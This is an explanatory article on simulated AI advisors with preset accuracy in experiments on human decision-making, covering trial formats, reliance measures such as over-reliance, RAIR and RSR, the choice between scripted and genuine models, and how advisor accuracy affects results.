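# Simulated AI advisors with preset accuracy in experiments on human decision-making

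## What a simulated AI advisor is

A simulated AI advisor is a source of advice that experimenters present to participants as an AI, although no model produces the advice during the study. The experimenters write a recommendation for each case beforehand, so they control how often the "AI" is right, which cases it gets wrong and, if the design calls for them, what confidence score or explanation comes with each recommendation. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction use such advisors to study how people decide with AI help, and in particular whether they can tell good recommendations from bad ones.

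Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. In most conditions, a simulated AI listed the ingredients and suggested swaps. The researchers did not train a model, because they wanted to control the kind and number of errors. They set the advisor to identify the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing the one with the second most, which was already a low-carbohydrate food. One version of the interface displayed a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image, although no processing was taking place.

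### One trial

In most experiments, participants see a case, give a first answer, receive the advice and then give a final answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used hotel reviews, some genuine and some made up by crowd workers. The participant reads a review, decides alone whether it is genuine or fake, and rates their confidence on a seven-point scale. Then a line of advice appears, for instance that the AI predicts the review is fake. The participant keeps or changes the first answer and rates their confidence again. Each of 200 participants did this for 16 reviews, with no feedback between them and a bonus of 12 cents for every correct decision.

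In the sequential format, participants answer before seeing the advice and then give a final answer. In the concurrent format, the case and the advice appear on the screen together and participants answer once. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) weigh the two in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. Sequential trials isolate the effect of the advice, because the researcher knows what the person thought before seeing it. But many real decisions have no independent first step, and a person who has already committed to an answer may anchor on it, so Schoeffer and colleagues use the concurrent format.

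The sequential format may also affect the result. In the meal study, Buçinca and colleagues tried to force people to think by having them answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or press a button to request it. When the advisor was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people who saw the advice at once accepted its choice 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the three forcing designs combined. The three did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show how much answering first contributes by itself. Still, using the sequential format to measure how readily people accept bad advice probably makes them a little less likely to accept it.

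### Measuring reliance

Suppose one participant judges 20 hotel reviews in the sequential format, and the script makes the advisor right on 15 of them.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 2 |

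In two other possible patterns, a person drops an answer that the advice has just confirmed. This participant never did that. Five measures of reliance can be calculated from the counts.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | final answers that match wrong advice ÷ all wrong-advice trials | 3 ÷ 5 = 60% |
| Under-reliance | final answers that go against correct advice ÷ all correct-advice trials | 4 ÷ 15 = 27% |
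| Switch rate | changes to the advised answer ÷ trials where the first answer differed from the advice | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | wrong first answers changed to match correct advice ÷ wrong first answers followed by correct advice | 3 ÷ 7 = 43% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ right first answers followed by wrong advice | 2 ÷ 3 = 67% |

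Over-reliance and under-reliance can be measured from just the advice and the final answer, so they work in either format. A study should report both, because anything that makes people more compliant in general will lower under-reliance and raise over-reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, predicts that explanations shown when a user's trust is low will reduce under-reliance without an equal rise in over-reliance.

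The switch rate can be calculated only if participants answer before they see the advice, and it counts good and bad switches alike. Of the four switches in the table, three corrected a mistake and one introduced a mistake. The switch rate combines the two ratios below it in the table, and their weights depend on how many disagreements involve correct advice, which the experimenter partly controls in a scripted study.

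Schemmer and colleagues proposed RAIR and RSR to separate good switches from bad ones. They objected to the simpler measures because a final answer can match the advice without having been influenced by it. On two of the three over-reliance trials in the example, the participant had already given the wrong answer before the advisor repeated it. On the third, the participant switched from a right answer to the wrong one the advisor gave. RAIR and RSR therefore leave out every trial on which the first answer and the advice agreed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) adopts both ratios, calls the switch rate the "switch fraction", and adds accuracy on the disagreement trials alone, which is 5 out of 10 in the example.

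The drawback is that RSR is calculated from few trials. The participant's RSR rests on three, so one different decision would have moved it by 33 percentage points. The hotel-review study had eight wrong-advice trials per person. If participants' unaided accuracy of about 55% held on those eight, each person's RSR rested on four or five decisions.

Comparing papers is harder still because researchers use "over-reliance" for different fractions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review by Raees and Papangelis (2026) of how researchers measure reliance, gives a formula in its appendix that divides the number of right first answers changed to wrong ones by the number of initial disagreements. For the 20 trials above, that is 1 ÷ 10. Schemmer and colleagues use the word only when a person starts out right and then follows wrong advice, so the matching rate is 1 − RSR, or 1 ÷ 3. Depending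 on the convention, the same participant over-relied 60%, 33% or 10% of the time. Under-reliance is 27%, 57% or 40% under the same three conventions, so their ranking changes from one measure to the other.

None of these figures measures how well the participant did. The participant's first answers were right on 11 of 20 reviews (55%) and the final answers on 13 (65%). Researchers call this kind of improvement on the person alone augmentation. It falls short of synergy, which means beating the better of the person and the AI alone, because the advisor scored 75%. Schemmer and colleagues, who call synergy complementary team performance, require it for "appropriate reliance", but their own participants did not achieve it. A participant who accepted all 20 recommendations would have scored 75%, ten points better than the one in the table, with an over-reliance of 100%. Schoeffer and colleagues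 therefore insist on keeping reliance and decision quality separate.

The example has only two possible answers. With more, a person can reject wrong advice and still be wrong. In the meal study, people chose from about ten ingredients. When they saw wrong advice immediately, 64% of their choices followed it, 27% were other mistakes and 8% were right. People without AI were right on 49% of the same questions. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the distance from the first estimate to the final one, divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice (listed in *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026). Someone who guesses 100 jellybeans, hears 140 and settles on 110 has a weight of advice of 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25.

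### The range of advisors

"AI advice" in a paper's abstract can mean several different arrangements, which vary in how much of the advisor the experimenter made up.

In some experiments, a person plays the AI. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, had 260 people plan a holiday from Montreal with a conversational agent that was really a remote human operator. The researchers varied only the metaphor that introduced the agent, such as a toddler or a shrewd executive, and the operators did not know which one a participant had read. Participants rated the agent as more usable after a metaphor that promised little competence. A human operator makes sense for open conversation, where nobody can write every reply in advance, but the advice then varies from one participant to the next. Strictly speaking, this method is related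 to the simulated advisor but distinct from it, because nobody has fixed the advice beforehand.

A fixed script removes that variation. The meal study is a clear example, though its script was only partly invented. Buçinca and colleagues calculated the suggested swaps from a database of flavour molecules covering 936 ingredients and from the carbohydrate content of each food, but they made up the image recognition and its failures.

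With a curated sample, a real model produces the advice and the experimenter sets its accuracy by choosing the cases. Schemmer and colleagues trained a classifier that distinguished fake from genuine hotel reviews with 86% accuracy. They then chose 16 reviews for each participant, with four correctly classified and four misclassified reviews of each type, so that the classifier was right on exactly half, no better than chance. All predictions and explanations came from the model, and participants received no figures on its performance.

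An experimenter can also keep the cases and alter the outputs. For example, they can make the same classifier wrong about a review by showing "genuine" where the model predicted "fake". If the interface also highlights words as evidence for the prediction, those words will support the opposite of the displayed advice unless the experimenter changes them too.

The last type of advisor is a real model whose outputs participants see unaltered, on cases that the experimenter did not select based on whether the model was right. The experimenter therefore doesn't choose the errors, and there may be few of them. At 86% accuracy, 16 randomly drawn reviews would contain about two errors per participant, compared with eight in the curated sample.

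### Where the practice came from

The four-step trial comes from the judge-advisor paradigm in psychology, in which a "judge" makes a decision, hears from an "advisor" and decides again. The judge remains responsible for the outcome. Raees and Papangelis credit the approach to a 1995 paper by Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley, *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. The advisors in that literature were historically human, and Schemmer and colleagues say it mainly concerns whether people accept advice. Their RAIR and RSR metrics keep the two-answer structure and also measure whether accepting the advice was correct.

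Setting an advisor's accuracy in advance has a precedent in research on unreliable automation. Schoeffer and colleagues cite 2007 work by Rovira and colleagues and by Wickens and Dixon on how the reliability of automated support affects its users' decisions. That research also has older terms related to over- and under-reliance. John Lee and Katrina See gave "misuse" and "disuse" as two examples of inappropriate reliance in their 2004 article *Trust in Automation*.

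In interface design, this kind of pretence is called a Wizard of Oz study, in which participants believe they are using a working system that is actually run by a person or a script. Raees and Papangelis cite *Wizard of Oz Studies: Why and How* when they discuss studies that simulate their AI. Nils Dahlbäck, Arne Jönsson and Lars Ahrenberg presented that paper in 1993.

### How common it is

Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for peer-reviewed experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour, not only from questionnaires. They narrowed 729 results to 22 papers, classifying 7 as using a simulated AI and 15 as using an actual one. Of the 22 papers, 20 include a sequential design and 4 a concurrent one (some include both). The most common reliance measure is over-reliance, used in 13 papers, followed by relative AI reliance (RAIR) in 10, relative self-reliance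 (RSR) in 9, and under-reliance and the switch rate in 8 each.

A third is a substantial share, but it comes from only 22 papers, and the search left out studies that looked only at trust, accuracy or simple agreement with the AI. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, had already found more than 80 studies with human participants, mostly by going through conference proceedings from 2018 to 2021. In some of these studies, researchers invented the task as well as the advisor, asking participants to predict aliens' food preferences or choose medicines for them. Lai and colleagues note that made-up tasks are easy for lay people and help to control for confounding factors, but that the results may not carry over to real applications. Simulated advisors involve a similar trade-off between experimental control and relevance to real applications.

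The split of 7 to 15 probably also understates how often experimenters control the advisor's errors. Raees and Papangelis list the hotel-review study under the model it trained, a support vector machine, so it presumably counts among the 15 with an actual AI. But the researchers still chose the error rate that participants saw, as they would have with a scripted advisor.

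## Choosing between a script and a genuine model

The main argument for scripting an advisor is control, which includes several separate benefits. Experimenters can get some of them with a genuine model.

### What control buys

A study of over-reliance needs wrong advice, and a good model gives little of it. In the meal study, each participant answered 24 questions, not counting practice, and the script made the advisor wrong on six. If the study had used a model with 95% accuracy and picked 24 meals at random for each participant, about 29% of participants would have seen no errors. Participants would have had to answer 120 questions each to see six errors on average.

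The effect appeared on those six errors. Across all questions, people chose the right ingredient to remove 56% of the time when they saw the advice immediately and 57% of the time with the forcing designs. On the wrong-advice questions, they did so 8% and 27% of the time, respectively. Buçinca and colleagues also had 663 answers to wrong advice, enough to split participants by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Among those who enjoy it more, forcing cut over-reliance from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, over-reliance fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

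The same figures imply that people were right on about 72% of the correct-advice questions when the advice came at once and about 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore seems to have lowered people's accuracy when the advisor was right, and at 75% advisor accuracy this loss roughly cancelled out the gain when the advisor was wrong. If the advisor had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have scored about four points lower with forcing. The finding that forcing made no difference overall therefore depends on the advisor accuracy that the researchers chose.

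A script also lets the experimenter vary accuracy while the cases stay the same. Suppose two groups each judge 20 cases, with an advisor that is right on 18 for one group and 12 for the other. With a script, the experimenter only has to reverse the advice on six cases. With a genuine model, the experimenter has to replace six cases the model gets right with six it gets wrong, and people probably find those harder too. If people working alone are right on 70% of the cases the model gets right and 50% of the cases it gets wrong, then even without advice, the group with the more accurate advisor would score 68% and the other group 62%.

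Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, used this freedom to build a market of invented AI systems. Their 330 participants faced 30 questions about skin lesions, loan applications and hotel reviews, and could answer each one themselves or hand it to one of ten AIs. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15% of the time. (One sentence in the paper gives 15% as the lemons' error rate, but the payoffs are based on 15% accuracy.) The questions were the same in every condition, but the number of lemons among the ten AIs was three, six or nine.

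A right answer earned 30 coins. At the study's assumed human accuracy of 55%, answering alone is worth 16.5 coins. Picking an AI at random is worth 20.25 coins with three lemons, 13.5 with six and 6.75 with nine, so people should delegate with three lemons and answer alone with six or nine. Participants did delegate less as lemons became more common, but not nearly enough. Some groups could see each system's test accuracy, though a third of the lemons also had a high score. These groups delegated about as many questions as the groups without this information but chose better systems, earning 36 more coins per ten-question task with three lemons, 24 more with six, and a non-significant 8 more with nine. A last group could see exactly which system was good and still delegated only 58% of its questions.

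Nobody could run that study with genuine models, because no such market exists with a known number of lemons. The same problem arises when a tool has not been built yet. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) is about an assistant that offers unprompted help to people exploring a data dashboard. Before building it, the researchers ran a Wizard of Oz study with 14 people. One researcher played the AI, watching each participant's screen, listening to them think aloud and sending messages over Zoom chat. The researchers used the study to find out what people want from such a tool, not to judge whether the messages worked.

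A scripted advisor also lets researchers give every condition the same advice. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) tested whether the stated source of the advice matters. Participants judged 32 items of one kind, such as the period of a painting or whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, using a slider between two labels in the sequential format. The researchers told one group that the advice came from an AI and the other that it came from people. Both groups received the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, which the researchers shifted at random on half the items.

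| Task | Moved their answer after "AI" advice | Moved their answer after "human" advice |
|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| City in a photograph | 54.5% | 48.2% |
| Income of a person in census data | 47.5% | 41.8% |
| Sarcasm in a comment | 34.0% | 39.8% |

Sarcasm was the only task at which participants expected people to do better than an AI. Among the answers that switched from one label to the other, the weight of advice did not differ significantly between the groups. Because the advice came from the same source and went through the same random shifts, the label is the natural explanation for the gaps in the table.

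Researchers can also keep advice identical across conditions with a genuine model, as long as they record its output beforehand. Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 37 dermatologists, who looked at photographs of skin lesions and decided whether to take a biopsy. This time the advice came from an image-recognition network that the researchers had trained, so "human" was the false label. The dermatologists moved their answers on 29.7% of the lesions with the AI label and on 29.8% with the human label. The participants, the task and the source of the advice had all changed, so the experiment can't show why the gap between the labels disappeared.

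A script lets researchers change one feature of the advice and keep the others fixed. This is hard with a genuine model, in which one calculation often produces the recommendation, the confidence score and the explanation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people whether the fat content of a meal was above a certain percentage. The AI's explanation either listed the ingredients it had recognised or showed four plates it considered similar. Two genuine systems that worked in these ways would make different mistakes, so a difference in the results could come from the mistakes instead of the explanations. The researchers therefore scripted both advisors to be right 75% of the time. Participants noticed more of the errors when they saw the similar plates, but they trusted and preferred the ingredient lists.

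An experimenter can also leave out the explanation. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a hidden assistant played recorded answers to moral dilemmas in a set order. Some participants heard only a decision, while others also heard a sentence or two of philosophical justification. The experimenter can also decide how bad each error is. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), participants in an augmented reality study chose targets with help from a simulated advisor. Of its eight suggestions per condition, five were the best target, two were mediocre and one was the worst available. The researchers counted a mediocre suggestion as half right, so average accuracy was 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75.

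### What it costs

The experimenter has to invent a scripted advisor's errors, and these can be unlike any a model would make. In the meal study, every error was a missed ingredient, so participants could catch it by comparing the list with the photograph. In the fat-content study, the advisor mistook apples and beets on one plate for avocados and bacon. A trained network might never make that error, or it might make it on every plate with beets, and users could then learn to watch for beets. Errors that an experimenter scatters across cases have no such pattern for people to learn.

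The lemons are even odder. On a question with two possible answers, a system that is right 15% of the time is very informative, because anyone who reversed its answers would be right 85% of the time. Participants couldn't do this, since handing over a question meant accepting the AI's answer. This doesn't affect the economics of the market, where it only matters that lemons lose money, but it makes the lemons a poor model of bad AI products. Erlei and colleagues suggest repeating the work with real systems and more dimensions of quality.

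The "AI" advice in the painting and sarcasm tasks had the opposite problem of being too similar to human judgment. It was the average of a crowd's answers, so it was probably wrong on many of the items that participants also got wrong. A genuine model would probably share fewer of their errors, so they could learn more from it.

A script also depends on participants believing that it is an AI. Collins (2026), in *The AI behind the curtain*, asks whether participants in the meal study thought an AI was really making the suggestions, and whether those who doubted it followed the advice less. If so, the experimenter controls the advice but has less control over what participants think they are dealing with. Collins argues that results from invented AI carry over to real AI only if participants believed the AI was real and it produced the same behaviour as real AI would have. He says that researchers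 rarely test either condition. This criticism is fair, but it threatens the 64% figure for over-reliance more than the comparison between interfaces, because doubt about the AI would lower reliance in every version of the meal interface.

Finally, a script cannot show how well a particular system works with its users. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) needed to know this in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*. They studied content moderation, where there are too many comments for a person to check each one. They proposed that moderators write rules in advance, each naming a keyword. The system would report a comment if it contained the keyword and the model predicted that it was toxic. A good rule picks out comments on which the model is reliable.

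The researchers trained a classifier on 70,000 Wikipedia comments and recruited 240 crowdworkers to write rules. Half worked with other Wikipedia comments and half with comments from Reddit, which were not in the training data. On Wikipedia, the rules combined with the model were more precise than the model alone and beat keyword rules that reported every matching comment. On Reddit, the combination improved on the model but didn't beat the keyword rules.

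An ordinary script could not have replaced this classifier. Participants searched more than 20,000 comments for any word they liked to find out where the model could be trusted, and random errors would have given them no pattern to find. The researchers also tried a version of the model on a live Reddit forum, where the moderators asked them to switch it off because it flagged too many harmless comments.

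Using a genuine model gave the experimenters less control. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its reports that are correct with the share of toxic comments it finds, fell from about 0.8 on Wikipedia to about 0.6 on Reddit, but the comments also differed. On Reddit, two slurs appeared in so many of the toxic comments that a person could outperform the model by reporting every comment that contained either one. The plain rules may have done better there because the model was worse, because the comments were easier to catch with keywords, or both. The experimenters also couldn't change the highlighted words while keeping the prediction, because the classifier selects some words from a comment and bases its prediction on those alone.

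### Options in between

An experimenter can choose how much of a genuine model to keep, from an unaltered model to a full script. The mildest change is to train a less accurate model. Collins mentions withholding some of the data from a statistical model, which lowers its accuracy and gives participants information that the model lacks. The advice is still the model's own output, but the experimenter can't set its accuracy exactly or choose which cases it gets wrong.

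A curated sample, such as the 16 hotel reviews in the study by Schemmer and colleagues, keeps the model's real errors, each with its own explanation and confidence score, but it distorts calibration. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident on 80 reviews, of which it gets 72 right, and 70% confident on 20, of which it gets 14 right. Its overall accuracy is 86% and its confidence scores are perfectly calibrated. If the experimenter draws eight right and eight wrong predictions at random, on average only about 59% of the sampled predictions with 90% confidence will be right, and about 28% of those with 70% confidence.

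| Confidence shown | Right in the full set | Right in the curated sample |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72 of 80 (90%) | about 6.7 of 11.3 (59%) |
| 70% | 14 of 20 (70%) | about 1.3 of 4.7 (28%) |

Participants who trust the scores will do badly, and the model will look overconfident although it isn't. The experimenter can hide the scores or recalculate them for the sample, but recalculated scores are no longer the ones the model produced.

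Flipping a real model's predictions keeps the original cases and lets the experimenter choose where the errors fall. Rastogi and colleagues did this on some trials of a 2022 study. A few flips do little harm, but larger changes turn the advisor into a script. Bringing an 86% accurate classifier down to 50% on 100 cases means flipping 36 correct predictions, so 36 of the 50 errors are ones the classifier never made. Flipping also makes confidence scores misleading or implausible. Suppose the classifier labeled a review fake with 97% confidence and the experimenter shows "genuine" instead. If the score stays at 97%, the model appears highly confident in an error it never made. If the score changes to 3%, participants will see that something is wrong.

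Adding noise produces more believable errors. Vodrahalli and colleagues shifted their crowd averages by a fifth of the slider's width on half of the items, as often towards the correct answer as away from it, and the same method would work on a model's scores. On a scale from 0 to 100 where anything above 50 favours the correct answer, a score of 62 that moves down by 20 becomes 42 and is now wrong, while 85 becomes 65 and is still right. New errors appear only where the original score was near the midpoint, and they have low confidence. None of them are the confident mistakes that probably mislead people most. Noise also makes accuracy harder to set. The crowd averages started out 80 to 90% accurate, and after the shifts their expected accuracy ranged from 73% to 81% depending on the task, although participants were told 80% every time.

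### Whether language models change the choice

Building a model used to be a serious obstacle. For the content-moderation study, the researchers needed a large set of labelled comments and had to further train two copies of BERT, an earlier language model. Today an experimenter can get a working advisor for almost any task by writing a prompt. Collins concludes that "the technical excuse for synthetic AI has weakened", and that researchers could avoid most of the deception with some thought and work.

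That is true, but the reason given in the meal study was control, which a chatbot does not provide. Participants who ask a live language model about the same case can get different answers, so advice varies within a condition. The experimenter finds out how accurate the advice was only after collecting the data. The company that runs the model may also replace it before anyone can repeat the experiment. Collins admits that moving to real language models reduces control, and adds that he has seen few ChatGPT experiments that taught him something useful or were still current when published.

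Recording the model's answers in advance solves much of this. The experimenter runs the model once on a large set of cases, saves each answer with its explanation, and shows participants a selection. Everyone sees the same advice, and it comes from a real AI. A model that is 95% accurate makes about six errors in 120 questions, which is far too many questions for a participant but easy for a language model to get through. Most of the work is then in preparing the cases, because the experimenter needs a correct answer for each one. The experimenter can still only use errors that the model made, and the selection has the same calibration problem as any other curated sample.

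Experimenters can also have a language model write the advisor's messages. In the dashboard study, the researcher who played the assistant sometimes had GPT-4o draft a message and then edited it. An experimenter could similarly ask a model to argue for a wrong answer chosen beforehand. The explanation would be fluent, and participants would find it harder to notice that a person was involved. But the advisor would still be simulated, since the model would be following instructions and might never have made that mistake on its own.

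### Matching the advisor to the question

For many questions about interfaces, recorded answers from a genuine model now seem a better starting point than a script, which can still supply whatever the recordings lack.

| Research question | Suitable advisor | What the experimenter gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Does a change to the interface help people reject wrong advice? | Curated sample of recorded answers, or a script if the model makes too few errors | The model's real error rate |
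| Do people rely less on a less accurate advisor? | Script, with the same cases at every accuracy | Realistic errors |
| Does the label "AI" or "human" change how people use advice? | Any advice recorded beforehand and shown to both groups | Truthful labels in at least one group |
| Does one style of explanation work better than another at equal accuracy? | Script | The link between the explanation and how a model reached its answer |
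| Do a particular model's explanations help people catch its errors? | That model, unaltered or in a curated sample | Choice over the kind of error |
| How do people react to errors on particular cases? | Flipped predictions, without the original explanations | Errors that the model would have made |
| What do people want from a system that nobody has built? | A person playing the system, or a script if the replies are predictable | Identical advice, if a person plays the system |
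| How do people choose among good and bad AI products? | Script with a known share of bad products | The ways in which real products fail |
| Does a person with this system outperform both the person and the system alone? | The unaltered system, on cases typical of its use | Control over the number and placement of errors |
| How do people work with a chatbot in open conversation? | Live language model, with every exchange saved | Identical advice, and exact repetition later |

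## Setting how often, and when, the advisor is wrong

The accuracy of a simulated advisor determines both the quality of the advice participants receive and how many trials with wrong advice each participant provides for measuring over-reliance.

### How many errors a study needs

Suppose a participant judges 20 cases with an advisor that is right on 75% of them, so the advice is wrong on five. Suppose also that the participant's true over-reliance is 0.3, meaning they would accept 30% of wrong advice in the long run. With only five wrong-advice trials, the measured rate can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The standard error, the typical gap between the measured rate and the true one, is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 5), or about 0.20.

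At 95% accuracy, the advice is wrong in only one of the 20 trials. The measured rate is then either 0 or 1, and its standard error is about 0.46. A participant would have to judge 100 cases to see five errors from this advisor.

| Advisor's accuracy | Wrong-advice trials in 20 | Standard error of one person's over-reliance (true rate 0.3) | Trials needed for five errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.14 | 10 |
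| 60% | 8 | 0.16 | 13 |
| 70% | 6 | 0.19 | 17 |
| 75% | 5 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.23 | 25 |
| 90% | 2 | 0.32 | 50 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.46 | 100 |

These figures help to explain why many studies use an accuracy between 70% and 80%. Below that range, errors are plentiful but the advisor is hardly worth consulting. On a task with two options, an advisor that is right half the time is no better than guessing. Above the range, errors are so rare that a session with enough of them becomes too long. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) lists seven earlier publications that reported over-reliance, in which participants solved between 20 and 50 tasks each.

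Precedent also influences the choice of accuracy. The augmented-reality study *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* gave its advisor an average accuracy of 0.75 and cited earlier experiments, including the meal study, as precedent. A convention can spread this way without anyone asking how accurate real systems are.

The case for 75% accuracy is weaker when participants are cheap to recruit, because researchers can add people instead of errors. Suppose true over-reliance averages 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between people, and the experimenter wants to detect a difference of ten percentage points between two groups (with the usual 80% power at the 5% level). That takes about 116 people per group if each sees five errors, as at 75% accuracy, and about 329 if each sees one, as at 95%. The higher accuracy therefore needs a little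 under three times as many people, although each sees only a fifth as many errors. Researchers can often afford that online, but usually not in a study of radiologists. Adding people helps only with estimates of group averages, because a single response to bad advice is little evidence about an individual.

The experimenter also has to decide whether to fix the number of errors or leave it to chance. If each recommendation has a 25% chance of being wrong, the number of errors in 20 trials has a standard deviation of about 1.9. Roughly 9% of participants will see two errors or fewer, and 10% will see eight or more. People in the same condition will therefore see advisors that seem anywhere from 60% to 90% accurate, which adds noise to every comparison.

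An exact count avoids this, but it can create a pattern. Zhang and colleagues put exactly one wrong prediction in every block of five tasks, to measure over-reliance ten times in a 50-task session. With feedback after each answer, an attentive participant could work out that once the error has appeared, the remaining predictions in the block will be correct. Errors are harder to predict when five are placed at random among 20 trials.

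### The advisor's accuracy and the person's

An advisor that is right 75% of the time is a great help to some people and a hindrance to others. Take a task with two options, and let *a* be the advisor's accuracy and *h* the person's accuracy alone. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the probability that it is the advisor is

a(1 − h) ÷ [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)].

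| Person's accuracy alone | Advisor at 60% | Advisor at 75% | Advisor at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 71% | 94% |
| 75% | 33% | 50% | 86% |
| 90% | 14% | 25% | 68% |

A person who is right 55% of the time, and who can't tell good advice from bad, should switch every time a 75% accurate advisor disagrees, even though that means an over-reliance of 100%. Someone who is right 90% of the time should ignore the same advisor. Experimenters therefore need to know how well people do without advice before they choose an accuracy, ideally from a pilot on the same cases. (The independence assumption fails if the advisor errs on the cases that people also find hard.)

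In the augmented-reality study, participants wearing a headset had 20 seconds to choose which coffee machine in a two-floor building would get them a cup soonest. In some trials they saw the machines on a flat map, and in others they saw them through the walls in an "X-ray" view. Without advice, the median score was 0.88 out of 1 with the map and 0.66 with the X-ray view. The simulated advisor scored 0.75 in both cases, so it was worse than people using the map and better than people using the X-ray view.

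In each set of eight trials, three suggestions were not the best option. Participants accepted an average of 0.72 of these with the map and 1.41 with the X-ray view. The researchers call the extra reliance inappropriate and link it to the difficulty of judging distances and queues through walls. But with the X-ray view, accepting every suggestion would have scored 0.75, while participants who combined the suggestions with their own judgment had a median of 0.70. They therefore had better reason to rely on the advisor with the X-ray view. Setting the advisor's accuracy a fixed amount above unaided performance with each display, say ten points, would have separated the effect of the display from the effect of how good the advisor was relative to the participants.

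At the other extreme is an advisor that carries no information. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 people to say whether each of 80 faces was a photograph of a real person or a synthetic image. Each face came with guidance supposedly from an AI or from humans, but the researchers had made it up, and it was right for exactly 40 faces. They swapped which faces had correct guidance between two versions of the study, to keep differences between the faces from affecting the results. Participants earned a flat £5 and got feedback only on three practice trials.

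The half-and-half design gives each person 40 wrong-advice trials, which reduces the standard error in the example above to 0.07. Participants agreed with the guidance on about 76% of the faces when it was right and 43% when it was wrong, with little difference between "AI" and "human" guidance. Overall they classified 66% of the faces correctly, compared with 67% in an earlier experiment without guidance.

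Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, following it more when it was useful, but a comparison with the baseline suggests otherwise. People who are right 67% of the time will agree with correct guidance on 67% of faces and with wrong guidance on 33%, even if they never look at it. The guidance raised agreement above those figures by nine percentage points when it was right and ten when it was wrong. It therefore influenced people about equally in both cases, and because it was right half the time, the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out.

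The guidance may even have done some harm. People in the earlier experiment had classified the chosen faces correctly about 71% of the time, so 67% could be too low a benchmark.

As in the meal study, the cancellation depends on the accuracy the researchers chose. If the same people had responded the same way to guidance that was 75% accurate, they would have scored about 71%, and with 95% accurate guidance they would have scored about 75%.

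In the same experiment, participants who said they had always used the guidance scored 62%, and those who said they had not used it scored 70%. Both groups agreed with correct guidance on an average of 29.6 faces out of 40, but the self-described users agreed with wrong guidance on 20.1 faces and the others on 14.0. Following bad advice probably explains some of the gap in scores, though people who are good at spotting synthetic faces may also feel less need for help.

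### What participants can learn about accuracy

Participants can respond to an advisor's accuracy only if they know it, and they learn very little about it in a short session. If someone gets feedback on 15 recommendations and sees that 12 were right, their best guess is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 93%. An advisor that is right 60% of the time will get 12 or more right in about 9% of such sessions, and one that is right 90% of the time will get 12 or fewer right in about 18%. Even 40 right out of 50 leaves an interval of 67% to 89%. An experiment that compares a 70% advisor with an 80% one therefore depends on participants reacting to a difference that most of them can't see.

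Participants who get no feedback can tell even less about the advisor's accuracy, because they can only compare its advice with their own opinion. On a two-option task with independent errors, a person with accuracy h and an advisor with accuracy a agree on a share ah + (1 − a)(1 − h) of cases. Someone who is right 55% of the time will agree with a 75% accurate advisor on 52.5% of cases and with a 95% accurate one on 54.5%, a difference of less than half a case over 20 trials. Someone who is right 90% of the time will agree with those advisors on 70% and 86% of cases, a difference of about three cases in 20. On a hard task with no feedback and no stated accuracy, participants have almost no way of noticing that the experimenter has changed the advisor. Unchanged reliance is therefore not evidence that people don't care about accuracy.

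Feedback after each trial fixes this, but it also raises people's unaided accuracy during the session, so an advisor that started out better than them may not stay better. Many experimenters confine feedback to practice. In the augmented-reality study, participants did four training trials, after which the headset highlighted the best machine, and then 32 trials with no feedback and no information about the advisor's accuracy. The researchers withheld both to keep trust in the AI from masking the effect of the display.

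Experimenters can instead tell participants how accurate the advisor is. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports large randomised experiments with lay people that varied a model's stated accuracy on data held back from training and the accuracy people then observed in use. The researchers measured trust by how often people revised their own predictions to match the model's, and by asking them. Both kinds of accuracy affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy could change depending on observed accuracy.

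So an experimenter can't treat a line such as "this system is 80% accurate" as a fixed nudge that works the same way at every level of real performance. To find out what each figure does, a study has to vary both. (A stated figure that the script doesn't live up to also raises questions of deception and belief.)

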